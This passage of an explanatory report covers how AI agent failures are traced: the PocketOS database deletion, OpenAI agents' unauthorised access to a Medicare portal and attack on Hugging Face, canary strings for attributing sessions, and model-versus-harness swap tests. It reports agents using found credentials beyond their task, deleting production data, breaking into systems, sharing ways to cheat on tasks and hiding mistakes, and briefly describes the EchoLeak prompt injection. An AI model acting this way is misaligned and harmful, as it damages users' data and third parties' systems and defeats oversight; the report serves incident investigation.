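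In the shop's case, averaging would hide the failure. The shop's deploy command would fit in the published cluster "Deploy bug fixes and patches to production web applications", which has an average risk of 3.6 and an average autonomy of 4.8, along with a great many deployments that went fine. Even when the classifier notices exceptions, a few high scores barely change the average. For example, if 995 calls in a cluster score 3 for risk and five score 10, the average is 3.035.

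The sample was large enough to contain fairly rare events. Something that happens in one call out of 10,000 should turn up about 100 times in a million. To find those calls, Anthropic would have to ask Claude a specific question about every call in the sample, such as whether the agent had changed the code only to satisfy a test. Anthropic can do that, but the idea for the question would often have to come from a user who had seen the result of the agent's work.

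So the study is decent evidence that most of what agents did through Anthropic's API in late 2025 and early 2026 looked low-risk. It wasn't designed to measure how often agents failed, and its figures shouldn't be used for that.

### Figures from other companies

The study covers only Anthropic's customers. Anthropic told the US government that no single company's users are representative, and it asked more companies to publish results, with shared definitions so that others could compare them. The study names one comparable analysis of usage data, by Yang and colleagues (2025), who used data from Perplexity, an AI search company. They found that productivity and learning tasks dominated, while Anthropic found mostly programming, though these findings could both be accurate for each company's own users.

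On September 16, 2026, OpenAI released six reports on misbehaving models, including models that hid mistakes from users and models that uploaded files to the internet to create citations. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said that the reports describe individual instances and are not evidence of how often such things happen. Nobody can combine these reports with Anthropic's study, which has rates but no individual failures, because the two concern different models in different settings.

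### The Medicare files

Developers sometimes lack records of what an agent did, and even with records they can be slow to find out. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had the records and still took about two months to learn what its agent had done.

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was researching public spending on medical care, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Without an account or password, it found a way to make the portal's server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

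Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) compiles the dates from OpenAI's account and other outlets' reporting. The July date below comes from Reuters.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models | 33 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the Medicare activity while reviewing older logs | about 58 |
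| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 84 |
| September 11 | Someone at the agency reads the email | 85 |
| September 15 | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber threats | 89 |
| September 22 | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details | 96 |

OpenAI found the activity in its own training and evaluation records. Because it had developed the model and was also running the agent, it didn't have to work around a customer's privacy settings or ask a separate product company for the trace. Nobody looked at the relevant part of the log until the attack on Hugging Face gave OpenAI a reason to review earlier activity.

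OpenAI then took almost four more weeks to tell the Australian government. It says it wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Better monitoring would not have shortened this delay, because OpenAI had decided to wait before disclosing what it knew.

For two months, neither the company sending the agent nor the Australian government agency receiving its requests noticed the access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach. A request sent through a public reporting page may not look much like a break-in to whoever runs the server.

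### OpenAI's log review

OpenAI kept searching its older logs after the Medicare discovery. Reuters reported on September 25 that the company expected the review to take months (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). One person briefed on the review estimated that OpenAI had found about two dozen incidents by mid-September, and the number was still rising. By early October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations and was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

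OpenAI says the review costs it more than $500,000 a day, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). At that rate, a 100-day review would cost about a dollar per gigabyte. The review is also slow. It had been under way for weeks, and the Medicare case was already international news, when OpenAI discovered on September 29 that in June its agents had accessed non-public data about bushfires on a New South Wales government website.

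Outsiders have found many of the incidents. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, Transluce, a nonprofit that researches AI systems, used open web data to trace further agent activity on US government sites and brought new details to OpenAI. Transluce could not clearly attribute all of the activity to OpenAI. Outside researchers can see what an agent left on a public page, but they usually need the developer's logs to confirm whose agent it was.

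A developer may already know about an incident that outsiders publish first. In September, a small group of investigators reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a mostly abandoned German wiki and used it to share ways of cheating on tasks. OpenAI officials already knew, according to The Business Times, which cites earlier Reuters reporting. The company said it hadn't disclosed the episode because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. In other cases, Seetharaman and colleagues write, problematic actions went unnoticed inside OpenAI for months. Outsiders can't tell whether the company knew until someone there explains.

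Companies also choose how widely to search. Reuters reported that OpenAI's lawyers discouraged the people investigating the Hugging Face attack from extending their work to other incidents, which OpenAI denies. About 100 people had some part in that investigation, which also turned up evidence of other incidents. The attack prompted Anthropic, Google and Meta to search too, and they found similar behaviour by their own agents.

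The review also found a privacy problem. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. The company trains on some consumers' data after removing names and other identifying details, which should make it hard to trace an image back to a person. This normally protects users, but it may also make it hard for OpenAI to work out whom to tell about a leak.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the review concerns its agents' use of the internet during training and evaluation, so it isn't a search of customers' API traffic. By default, OpenAI keeps its ordinary session logs for at most 30 days. If a customer's agent had got into the Medicare portal on June 18, the log would have been gone by July 18, about four weeks before the company found the activity in its own records.

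## Reconstructing one failure from records held by several parties

OpenAI's log review looks for failures in a developer's own records. Most people who have to trace a failure start with its effects, such as a damaged database or a wrong bill, and need records from companies that may not know anything happened. They should first preserve the records, then request the missing ones, then put everything on one timeline before testing explanations, because people who settle on a theory early tend to save only the records that bear on it.

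### Getting the records onto one timeline

Restoring a database or redeploying a website can destroy evidence by overwriting the state the agent left behind, so the investigator should copy that state first if the business can bear the delay. The copy should also include the session files, the agent's standing instructions and the harness's settings, because an automatic update may change the instructions and settings overnight.

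Other companies have to preserve their own records, so sending them a short message on the first day is more useful than sending a full complaint in the third week. The message should give the time of the failure, the account involved and any request IDs the harness saved, and ask the company to suspend deletion. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers and deployers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an investigation needs more time. They also suggest longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that help with financial decisions or can make purchases. They accept that a full investigation may be impossible under zero data retention.

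The next step is to request the records themselves, and it helps to ask for specific items. A user's contract is normally with the product company, so the product company will often have to approach the model developer. Ezell and colleagues list the exact model and system version, settings such as the temperature (which controls how random the model's choices are), the instructions the agent had for each tool, and the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. They also want to know how the agent got access to the tool (for instance, whether a user supplied the password), which an investigator could easily forget to ask.

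The investigator then has to put the records on one timeline, and the companies' clocks may disagree. Suppose the shop's harness logged sending the deploy command at 15:04:07, and the cloud host logged receiving it at 15:04:12. The connection might have been slow, or the host's clock might be five seconds fast. If other requests in the session show the same gap, a clock difference is more likely, and the investigator can subtract five seconds from all the host's times. If the gap varies, delay is more likely. A five-second error is enough to reverse the apparent order of an approval and the action it was supposed to authorise.

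Identifiers that appear in two companies' records are safer than times for matching entries. A request ID, a storage disk's ID or the code that marks one version of a file can show that two entries concern the same event even if the clocks are badly wrong.

### Testing explanations against the records

Once investigators have a timeline, they can list possible causes and ask which records would look different under each one. Ezell and colleagues draw on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where analysts trace a crash back through a chain of causes, from a pilot's mistake to the airline's practices. They sort the possible causes of an agent failure into three groups, which investigators can use to draw up their list.

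- System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training data and feedback, the training methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the harness.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular use. They include how the user worded the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it found or couldn't reach.
- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. They come last in the chain, and factors from the other two groups give rise to them.

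The table pairs the records that Ezell and colleagues discuss with the causes each can help test, using the example of the shop whose agent rounded every discount down.

| Record | Causes it helps to test | Question it could answer for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | System | Did the standing instructions stress passing tests above everything else? |
| User's prompts | Contextual | Did the programmer ask for whole percentages? |
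| Files and web pages the agent read | Contextual | Did an old file describe discounts as whole numbers? |
| Logs of the harness's components | System | Did the harness cut off part of the test's output? |
| Change logs for the model and harness | System | Did either one change shortly before the failure? |
| Tool versions, state and errors | Contextual | Did the test itself contain a wrong figure? |
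| Model's reasoning, replies and tool calls | All three | What did the agent look at before it edited the code? |

Cognitive errors are the hardest group to test, because different errors can produce the same edit. Any of four errors could have led the shop's agent to change the same line of code. It might never have opened the file with the discount rules, which would be a failure of observation. It might have read the file and misunderstood it. It might have understood the rule but rounded anyway because that made the test pass. Or it might have tried to round the price on the screen and changed the price on the bill by mistake. The list of files the agent opened would show whether it had opened the discount rules, and the model's reasoning might help identify the other three errors.

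Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" as a label for patterns in behaviour and don't assume that agents think as people do. They also warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect the process that produced its actions. So even with the full reasoning text, investigators still need to compare it with the tool calls.

Public information about a failure often fits several explanations. Ezell and colleagues examine EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that let a malicious email extract confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. The public advisories showed that Copilot's filters had missed the instructions hidden in the email, but not whether the model had mistaken those instructions for the user's or had told them apart and complied anyway. Marking outside text more clearly could help with the first error but might not help with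 the second.

Access to every record doesn't guarantee that the cause can be identified. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had the training records and change logs, but could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database, which those firms depended on. PocketOS was the user, Cursor made the agent, Anthropic trained the model inside it (Claude Opus 4.6), and the cloud host Railway stored the database.

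PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It looked for another and found an API token, a password for programs, in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove website domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete storage. The agent used the token to send Railway one request to delete a volume, the virtual disk that contained the production database. "It took 9 seconds," Crane writes, but he doesn't say which two events he was timing.

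Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that the request carried a valid token and that the API processed it as it would have processed one from a script. He adds that the token had access to everything in the account, the broadest access Railway offers.

The two accounts conflict on whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says Railway offered tokens limited to one project or one environment, but that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Crane seems to be right about operations, since Abdelwahab mentions that kind of limit only for outside apps that log in on a user's behalf. But a token limited to the staging environment presumably wouldn't have worked on the production volume.

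The next table separates what the published accounts establish from what each company could have recorded. The last column is all inference from how such products normally work.

| Party | Established by published accounts | Could also have recorded (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The deletion request, the agent's later explanation, the project rules, an old backup | A session file on the programmer's machine, with the files the agent read and the results of its commands |
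| Cursor | Nothing published | The full prompt, each tool call, any request for approval, which protections were on; possibly none of this if a privacy setting prevented storage |
| Anthropic | Nothing published | Prompts, outputs and full reasoning until about May 24, if Cursor used Anthropic's own API on standard terms |
| Railway | A valid request to delete a production volume, the token's scope, off-site backups | The exact time, the sender's network address, and earlier requests that used the same token |

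A separate post by Abdelwahab about delayed deletion gives some support to the Railway inference. The simplified code in the post passes along the IDs of the volume and the user who asked to delete it. The older API route that the agent used may have kept less information.

The most useful missing records cover the steps just before the deletion. If the agent used the token to ask Railway for a list of volumes, Railway's reply might show whether the volume carried a production label. Otherwise, the agent got the volume's ID from somewhere else, perhaps a settings file, and an investigator would need Cursor's trace or the programmer's session file to find out where. The difference matters because a fix that stops agents from overlooking a label might not prevent a deletion by an agent that never saw one.

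The contextual factors in this case are fairly well established. The token gave the agent far more access than its task needed, and the API deleted a production volume without asking for confirmation. The system factors are much less clear. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop dangerous commands, but he doesn't say whether that feature was on or whether it would have recognised a deletion request to an outside service. Comparison tests would be needed to find out whether another model in the same harness would have done the same thing.

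### The agent's explanation of itself

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. He calls the reply a confession in the title of his post, and describes it as "the agent on the record, in writing." The reply opens by quoting a rule against guessing. The agent then wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked the volume's ID or read Railway's documentation, and had "violated every principle" it was given.

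The reply came from the same loop as everything else the agent wrote, with Crane's question added to the end of the prompt. If the earlier conversation was still in the prompt, the model could repeat parts of it accurately, including the rules and the command. But it had no stored account of why it had produced the command, so whatever it wrote about its reasons was a new guess based on the prompt, which may no longer have included its earlier reasoning.

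The question can also affect the answer. Ezell and colleagues note that people may reward a model for agreeable replies rather than correct ones, and that training on such feedback encourages flattery. A model that has just read an upset customer's question about a deleted database is likely to write an apology that lists some faults. Crane doesn't give the exact wording of his question. An investigator with the saved conversation could ask the question in several separate copies of it, phrased differently each time. If the explanations differed while the history stayed the same, they would be poor evidence of the cause.

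Parts of the reply still help identify which records to check. The agent wrote that Crane had never asked it to delete anything, and his prompts would confirm or refute that. The tool calls would show whether it had opened Railway's documentation. Its claim that it guessed the deletion would stay within staging is much harder to check. Reasoning text from before the deletion would be better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, but it could also fail to reflect how the agent actually made the decision.

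One of the rules the agent quoted forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a program for tracking changes to code, so the rule doesn't literally cover deleting a disk at a cloud host, though a sensible reader would probably see that the same caution applies. If Cursor's standing instructions named only git, their wording could be a system factor that the agent's apology doesn't mention. The full prompt would show whether another rule covered cloud services. Crane says only that the rules the agent cited are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own project rules.

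The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of the details because the chatbot had reported some of them. The problem extends to accounts that look independent. Abdelwahab also writes that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem, but Railway's servers received only a request and a token, which don't show what the sender was trying to fix. He probably took the motive from Crane, and Crane may have taken it from the agent. If so, all the published accounts of the motive come from the model's answer to one question.

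### How much data PocketOS got back

On Saturday the loss looked severe because, according to Crane, the backups had been deleted with the volume and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendar entries and confirmation emails. Tool providers that had no part in the failure held the best surviving evidence of what the database had contained.

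Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab says that the customer is "back up with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the data came back "apparently in full" and reproduces a post in which Crane says that Railway has recovered it. But Crane is relaying a message from Railway's chief executive, so both statements come from Railway.

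Two other sources suggest a lasting loss. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* says that Railway restored the data within an hour on Sunday evening but a three-month gap remains. This gap is hard to believe, because it would mean Railway's work added nothing to the three-month-old copy PocketOS had already restored on Saturday. The article probably combines Crane's first post with the later news. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) mentions "significant data loss" in a summary that it labels as AI-generated.

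PocketOS most likely got all or nearly all of its data back. Neither company has published a count of the restored records or said when Railway made the backup it used, so some hours of data could be missing. PocketOS could check by comparing the restored bookings with Stripe's payment records for the same months.

The recovery also shows that an absence of records can be misleading. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters, and Abdelwahab explains that the older API route had only made the backups look unavailable. But Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and its screens showed no backups after the deletion, so anyone who relied on both would have reported a permanent loss.

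Railway then changed its API. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. According to Railway's changelog entry *Undoable deletes* (May 1, 2026), the 48-hour delay now covers the API too. Abdelwahab says Railway also delays deletion of the backups and will reconsider how it presents the choice of tokens.

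The gap between the website and the API had already affected another customer. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS failure. A Railway employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covers only deletions made through the website. Railway therefore had evidence of the hazard from an ordinary support request, regardless of what had sent the deletion.

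The delay protects customers from mistakes by scripts as well as agents, and Railway could introduce it without knowing why Claude had sent the request. It doesn't stop agents from using passwords they come across, which could happen with any cloud host. Only Cursor and Anthropic can change that behavior in the agent itself.

Neither Cursor nor Anthropic appears to have commented in the days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware had seen nothing from either company, and The Deep Dive wrote that neither had issued a public statement. They may have commented later or investigated privately. Crane's public post reached Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but it is unclear whether anyone at Anthropic looked up the session before the ordinary retention period ended.

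Public databases of AI incidents don't supply the missing evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page names Cursor as the developer in this case, although Cursor didn't train Claude Opus 4.6. Ezell and colleagues point out that this database and the OECD's draw on news articles, so they lack the logs and system details needed to identify a cause.

### Two inquiries into one event

Everyone in the PocketOS case knew whom to ask for records, because Crane had chosen Cursor and the model himself and Railway was his own cloud host. When a stranger's agent accesses an organisation's systems, the organisation doesn't know whom to ask, and may not even know that the visitor is an agent.

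*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes two investigations that began separately. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained an attack on its systems and started to reconstruct what the attacker had done. Meanwhile, OpenAI discovered unusual activity inside one of its own evaluations. Each company had half of the evidence, and nobody could attribute the attack until the two investigations connected.

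According to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage, the attack ran from July 11 to 13, Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. That finding came a week after the attack ended, even though OpenAI had both developed the model and run the agents.

Chocron and colleagues trace the delay to the lack of a link between the two sets of records. Hugging Face could see the requests and their effects, but it had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic as the company responsible and ask it to intervene. OpenAI had the detailed logs, but a company has no efficient way to use an outside report to find one session among the many running at the time.

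The agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 would address this by having agents identify themselves. Chocron and colleagues wanted a method that starts only after someone has reported harm and doesn't require every agent to disclose its owner all the time.

### Finding a session with a planted string

Their method is to plant a distinctive item, which they call a canary, in text that the agent will read and then look for it in the records of whichever company hosts the model. A canary can be very simple, such as an unusual product name on a web page or a made-up reference number in a help desk reply.

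Suppose an agent with a faulty stopping rule is sending a small company's help desk hundreds of messages an hour. The company reports it to an authorized party, which could be a law-enforcement agency, an infrastructure provider or a platform's abuse team. The search then has four steps.

1. The authorized party creates a random reference number and has the help desk include it in its next reply.
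2. It notes when the agent received the reply, say 14:03 UTC, and asks the participating model hosts to search from 14:01 to 14:05. The margin allows for queues and for clocks that disagree.
3. Each host looks for the number in the prompts it received during those four minutes.
4. A host that finds it identifies the session and the account. It can warn the customer, slow the agent down or suspend it, and it can pass the result to the authorized party for investigation or legal action.

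This works because the help desk's reply, including the reference number, becomes part of the agent's next prompt. The narrow time window also keeps the search small, because the host has to check only the sessions active then, not its whole log.

If the agent visits other sites but can't receive messages, the authorized party has to plant the string somewhere the agent is likely to look next. If the party guesses wrong, the agent never reads the string and the search finds nothing, but it doesn't point to an innocent customer.

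Chocron and colleagues tested the method on conversations, web pages and an agent that solved security puzzles on isolated servers. When the agent's operator made no attempt to avoid identification, the exact-string search recovered every reference code they placed in a conversation and every random identifier placed in a server's response. Web pages were less reliable, because many agents strip a page down before the model reads it. Simple extraction software kept nearly all the visible strings. Fewer survived when another language model did the extracting. They show results for only the top eight of 30 kinds of string, each of which survived more than 60% of the time.

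Ordinary processing can destroy an exact string in other ways. Speech recognition may transcribe a reference number incorrectly, and a harness that shortens a long conversation may drop the number. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues plant several broader features, such as a caller's mood, the topic of a conversation or the layout of a page. A classifier then looks for sessions that contain enough of these features. The table gives their results with five planted features and a cooperative operator.

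| Setting | Features needed for a match | Marked cases found | Unmarked cases wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Security puzzles | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The last column matters a great deal at the scale of a large model host. If 10,000 unrelated web sessions were active during the window, an error rate of 10.6% would produce 1,060 false matches. Requiring all five features cuts the rate to 2.0%, but that would still produce 200 false matches, and the search then finds only 86.3% of the marked pages. A random reference number of reasonable length should produce almost no false matches, so an investigator should prefer one wherever it is likely to survive.

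The results also come from fairly artificial conditions. A small language model wrote the test conversations, and the false-match rate for the security puzzles is based on only 150 sessions. The marked web pages and puzzle sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the planted features easier to find.

### What the search needs and what it costs in privacy

The method requires the model's host to keep prompts for at least a short time and link each one to an account. The host also has to answer honestly, and the authorized party has to reach the agent while it is still active. The method can't find an agent whose owner runs a downloaded model on private hardware.

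The PocketOS agent finished in seconds, so nobody could have planted a string in its input. But Chocron and colleagues also count any long enough piece of the agent's input as a usable string if it is unique within the window, so an existing record might serve the same purpose. The volume's ID appeared in the command the model wrote, and it would have appeared again in the history the harness sent with the next request. Railway could in principle have given Anthropic that ID and the time of the deletion. Chocron and colleagues didn't test this extension of their proposal.

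Finding the account behind a request may not identify the operator who deployed the agent. Chocron and colleagues assume that the operator holds the account with the model's host, but a product company may hold it instead. Tracing a Cursor session, for example, might lead only to Cursor, which would then have to match the request to a user in its own records. If the model was used through Amazon Bedrock, the inquiry would have to go to AWS rather than to the model's developer.

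The method reduces privacy because it requires hosts to keep prompts after answering them, so its wide use would put pressure on hosts to give up zero data retention. The search needs only a narrow window of logs, and a brief cache might be enough if victims report quickly. A brief cache would not have helped with the Medicare access, which went unnoticed for two months.

The host also searches the prompts of every customer who was active in the window, nearly all of them unconnected to the incident. Chocron and colleagues keep the search inside the host so that the authorized party doesn't receive those customers' text. They want hosts to accept requests only from authenticated parties with a legitimate basis, limit how many requests each party can make, and keep records for audit. Someone should review a match before acting on it, and the threshold for a match should depend on how much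 damage a mistake would do.

The privacy risk depends largely on who counts as an authorized party. If someone planted a string in a document, the same request that identifies the owner of a runaway agent could identify a person whose agent read that document. The host keeps the request secret from the account's owner, who might never learn about the search. Audits and limits on requests would reduce the risk, but the people affected would still have to trust the host and the authorized party to follow the rules.

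## Deciding whether the model or the harness caused the failure

A complete trace of the shop's session could show that the agent read the discount rules, ran the failing test and then rounded the discounts down, but not whether another model would have done the same in that harness or whether the same model would have done better in a different one. To find that out, an investigator needs an experiment, which can be called a swap test. They run the same task many times, change either the model or the harness, and compare how often the agent fails.

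### Running a swap test

For the shop, each run would start from a copy of the code from before the agent's edit, with the programmer's original request and the same tools, permissions and time limit. The investigator also needs a better check than the discount test, because the agent passed it. They could use a list of 20 orders with their correct prices and count a run as a failure if any price is wrong.

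Suppose the failure rates came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harness 1 | 8% | 2% |
| Harness 2 | 3% | 2% |

The shop's agent was model A in harness 1. Replacing only the model cuts the failure rate from 8% to 2%, and replacing only the harness cuts it from 8% to 3%. Someone who tried just one of these swaps would blame whichever part they replaced. Replacing both brings the rate to 2%, an improvement of six points rather than the eleven you would get by adding the separate effects.

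The reason is that the model and the harness interact, meaning the effect of changing one depends on the other. The gap between the models is six points in harness 1 (8 − 2) and one point in harness 2 (3 − 2), so the interaction is 6 − 1 = 5 points. Comparing the harnesses gives the same result, since the gap between them is five points for model A and zero for model B. Without an interaction, the gap between the models would be the same in both harnesses, and we could say how many points each part contributes. Here most of the extra failures appear only when model A runs in harness 1.

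Failure rates this low take a lot of runs to measure. With 100 independent runs in each cell of the table, a 95% confidence interval for the interaction would be about −2 to 12 points, so there might be no interaction. With 1,000 runs in each cell, or 4,000 in total, the interval would be about 3 to 7 points.

Where the runs start also matters. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,184 failed runs by coding agents that worked through typed commands. The median run lasted 27 steps, but the mistake that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7. In one run, the agent tried to change folders at step 2 and failed without any message, and the first error message appeared at step 23. If an investigator swapped in a new model at step 20 of that run, the new model would start with a mistake made 18 steps earlier. Unless the trace clearly shows where the run went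 wrong, it's safer to start from the beginning.

Even a careful swap of one model for another can change more than the model. In Codex, for example, it also changes the model-specific instructions in the prompt. The investigator could give both models the same instructions, but would then be testing a configuration that users don't run.

### The part of the table each company sees

In the shop's case, nobody would see all four numbers through their ordinary business. The next table is based on the generous assumption that each company can recognise a failure when it happens.

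| Party | Failure rates it could see | What it would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | 8%, and in practice just one failure | Nothing about the cause |
| Product company with harness 1, offering both models | 8% and 2% | Model A is the problem |
| Product company with harness 2, offering both models | 3% and 2% | The models are about equally good |
| Developer of model A | 8% and 3% | Harness 1 is the problem |
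| Developer of model B | 2% and 2% | The harness makes no difference |

Each company has done its arithmetic correctly, so the product company and the developer of model A could argue for months. Ordinary traffic is also a worse basis for comparison than an experiment, because customers bring different tasks to each harness. If harness 1 is popular with companies that have old, messy code, model A will fail more often in that harness even if the harness is good.

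Outside researchers can fill in the whole table because many harnesses are open source and anyone can pay to use most models. They usually use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring, rather than real customers' work.

### Four models in four harnesses

The largest of these experiments, reported in *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ran four models (DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.7 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) in four harnesses (Codex CLI, OpenCode, Pi CLI and DeepAgents). The six benchmarks covered software repair, terminal work, customer service, planning with very long inputs, simulated office work and producing files using ready-made skills. Each agent tried each task four times. Including some reference systems and stress tests, there were 52,168 runs. The DeepSeek model can't process images, so it wasn't tested on two of the benchmarks,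 and the overall comparisons use only the other three models.

We can make a real version of the invented table using the success rates of two of the models with two of the harnesses on 45 difficult software repairs.

| | DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 36.1% | 30.6% |
| OpenCode | 32.2% | 62.8% |

DeepSeek leads MiniMax by 5.5 points in Codex, but MiniMax leads by 30.6 points in OpenCode. Switching from Codex to OpenCode shifts the gap between the models by about 36 points, so the choice of harness decides which model looks better. How well Codex suits MiniMax depends on the benchmark. On the long-input benchmark, MiniMax scored 87% in Codex and no more than 24% in any of the other three harnesses.

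Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a run ended normally and handed in something the benchmark could score, whether or not it was right. They used this valid completion rate to calculate an interaction for every pairing:

residual = the pairing's rate − the model's average − the harness's average + the overall average

With the invented failure rates, the residual for model A in harness 1 is 8 − 5.5 − 5 + 3.75 = 1.25 points. In a two-by-two table, each residual is a quarter the size of the interaction, so the 1.25 here and the 5 earlier are two measures of the same pattern.

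Averages can hide interactions between a model and a harness. Kimi in Codex had a residual of −17.6 points on software repair and +14.4 on long inputs, but these largely cancelled out in the overall residual of +0.1. A product company choosing a model for a coding agent would need the software repair figure.

Whether a run finished validly was a poor guide to how well the agent did the work. On the simulated office tasks, Kimi scored 12 out of 100 in Codex, where every run finished validly, and 59 in DeepAgents, where only 53% did. In some runs, the model's reasoning announced an action, but the response then contained neither an action nor any visible text. This happened in 40.5% of Kimi's runs in Pi, 6.75% in Codex and none in the other two harnesses. Something else must account for most of the gap in scores for Pi and Codex, because the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the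 unaffected ones in the same harness.

Results also varied a lot between repeats of the same task. MiniMax in OpenCode solved 62.8% of the software repairs on an average try, but 82.2% at least once in four tries. So if the shop reran its task once with another model and got correct discounts, that would prove very little, because the original model might also have succeeded on a second try.

### Bugs that need both parts

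*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 32,373 reports and requests from the public trackers of four open-source projects: the coding agents Codex and Gemini-CLI and the agent-building toolkits LangChain and CrewAI. The researchers kept the 3,037 bugs that involved a call to a model and had attracted enough discussion to analyze. In 255 of these (8.4%), which they call agent-reactive bugs, the failure depended both on a particular response from the model and on how the harness handled it.

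The 8.4% is the share of well-discussed reports from four projects that involved both parts, and the share among all agent failures may differ. People don't report failures they haven't noticed. Even so, the largest group, 108 of the 255, were silent errors, in which the agent seemed to work normally but produced a wrong result without warning. The wrong discount would belong in this group.

The same kind of model behavior led to different symptoms in different harnesses. When a model called a real tool with an unexpected value, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases. Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model so that it could try again, and 13 of its 29 cases ended in a loop of failed attempts. CrewAI showed the user a raw error message in 5 of 7 cases. A user who reported any of these symptoms would be describing the harness's response, even if the model's call had triggered the failure.

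The researchers also recorded where users and maintainers, the people who look after these projects, thought the fix belonged. Users proposed a change to the harness's code or complained about the harness in 168 of the 255 reports, and complained about the model alone in only 7. Maintainers accepted a change to the harness in 62 cases and attributed the failure to the model in 39. In another 116 they took part but did neither, and in the remaining 38 no maintainer took part.

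These numbers probably exaggerate how strongly users blame the harness. Chen and colleagues count a proposed code change as support for fixing the harness, but that is the only kind of fix users can offer, since they can submit changes to Codex's code but can't retrain OpenAI's model.

In one dispute, Codex had overwritten a user's changes to a file without asking. The user suggested that the harness record each file's version and check it before applying the model's edit. An OpenAI maintainer replied that the team had tried this, and added, "This needs to be addressed at the model level." Both positions are reasonable, since a working check would protect Codex's users but not users of other harnesses.

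### Why the comparisons disagree

Other experiments have produced quite different results on how much the harness matters. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks from fields such as finance and engineering. In the OpenClaw harness, the share of tasks solved ranged from 4.3% with Grok 4.3 to 21.1% with GPT-5.5, a spread of 16.8 percentage points. Changing the harness changed the share by 4.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 for Claude Opus 4.7, and the researchers conclude that the model is the dominant factor.

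Zhao and colleagues compared seven models in three harnesses and found pass rates from 19% to 45% across the 21 pairings. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate in the MiniSWE harness but reached 40% in Terminus2, one point ahead of GPT-5. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks and found that the harness changed the pass rate by at most eight points.

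The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst result in each comparison. The ranges for Zhang and colleagues cover all six benchmarks.

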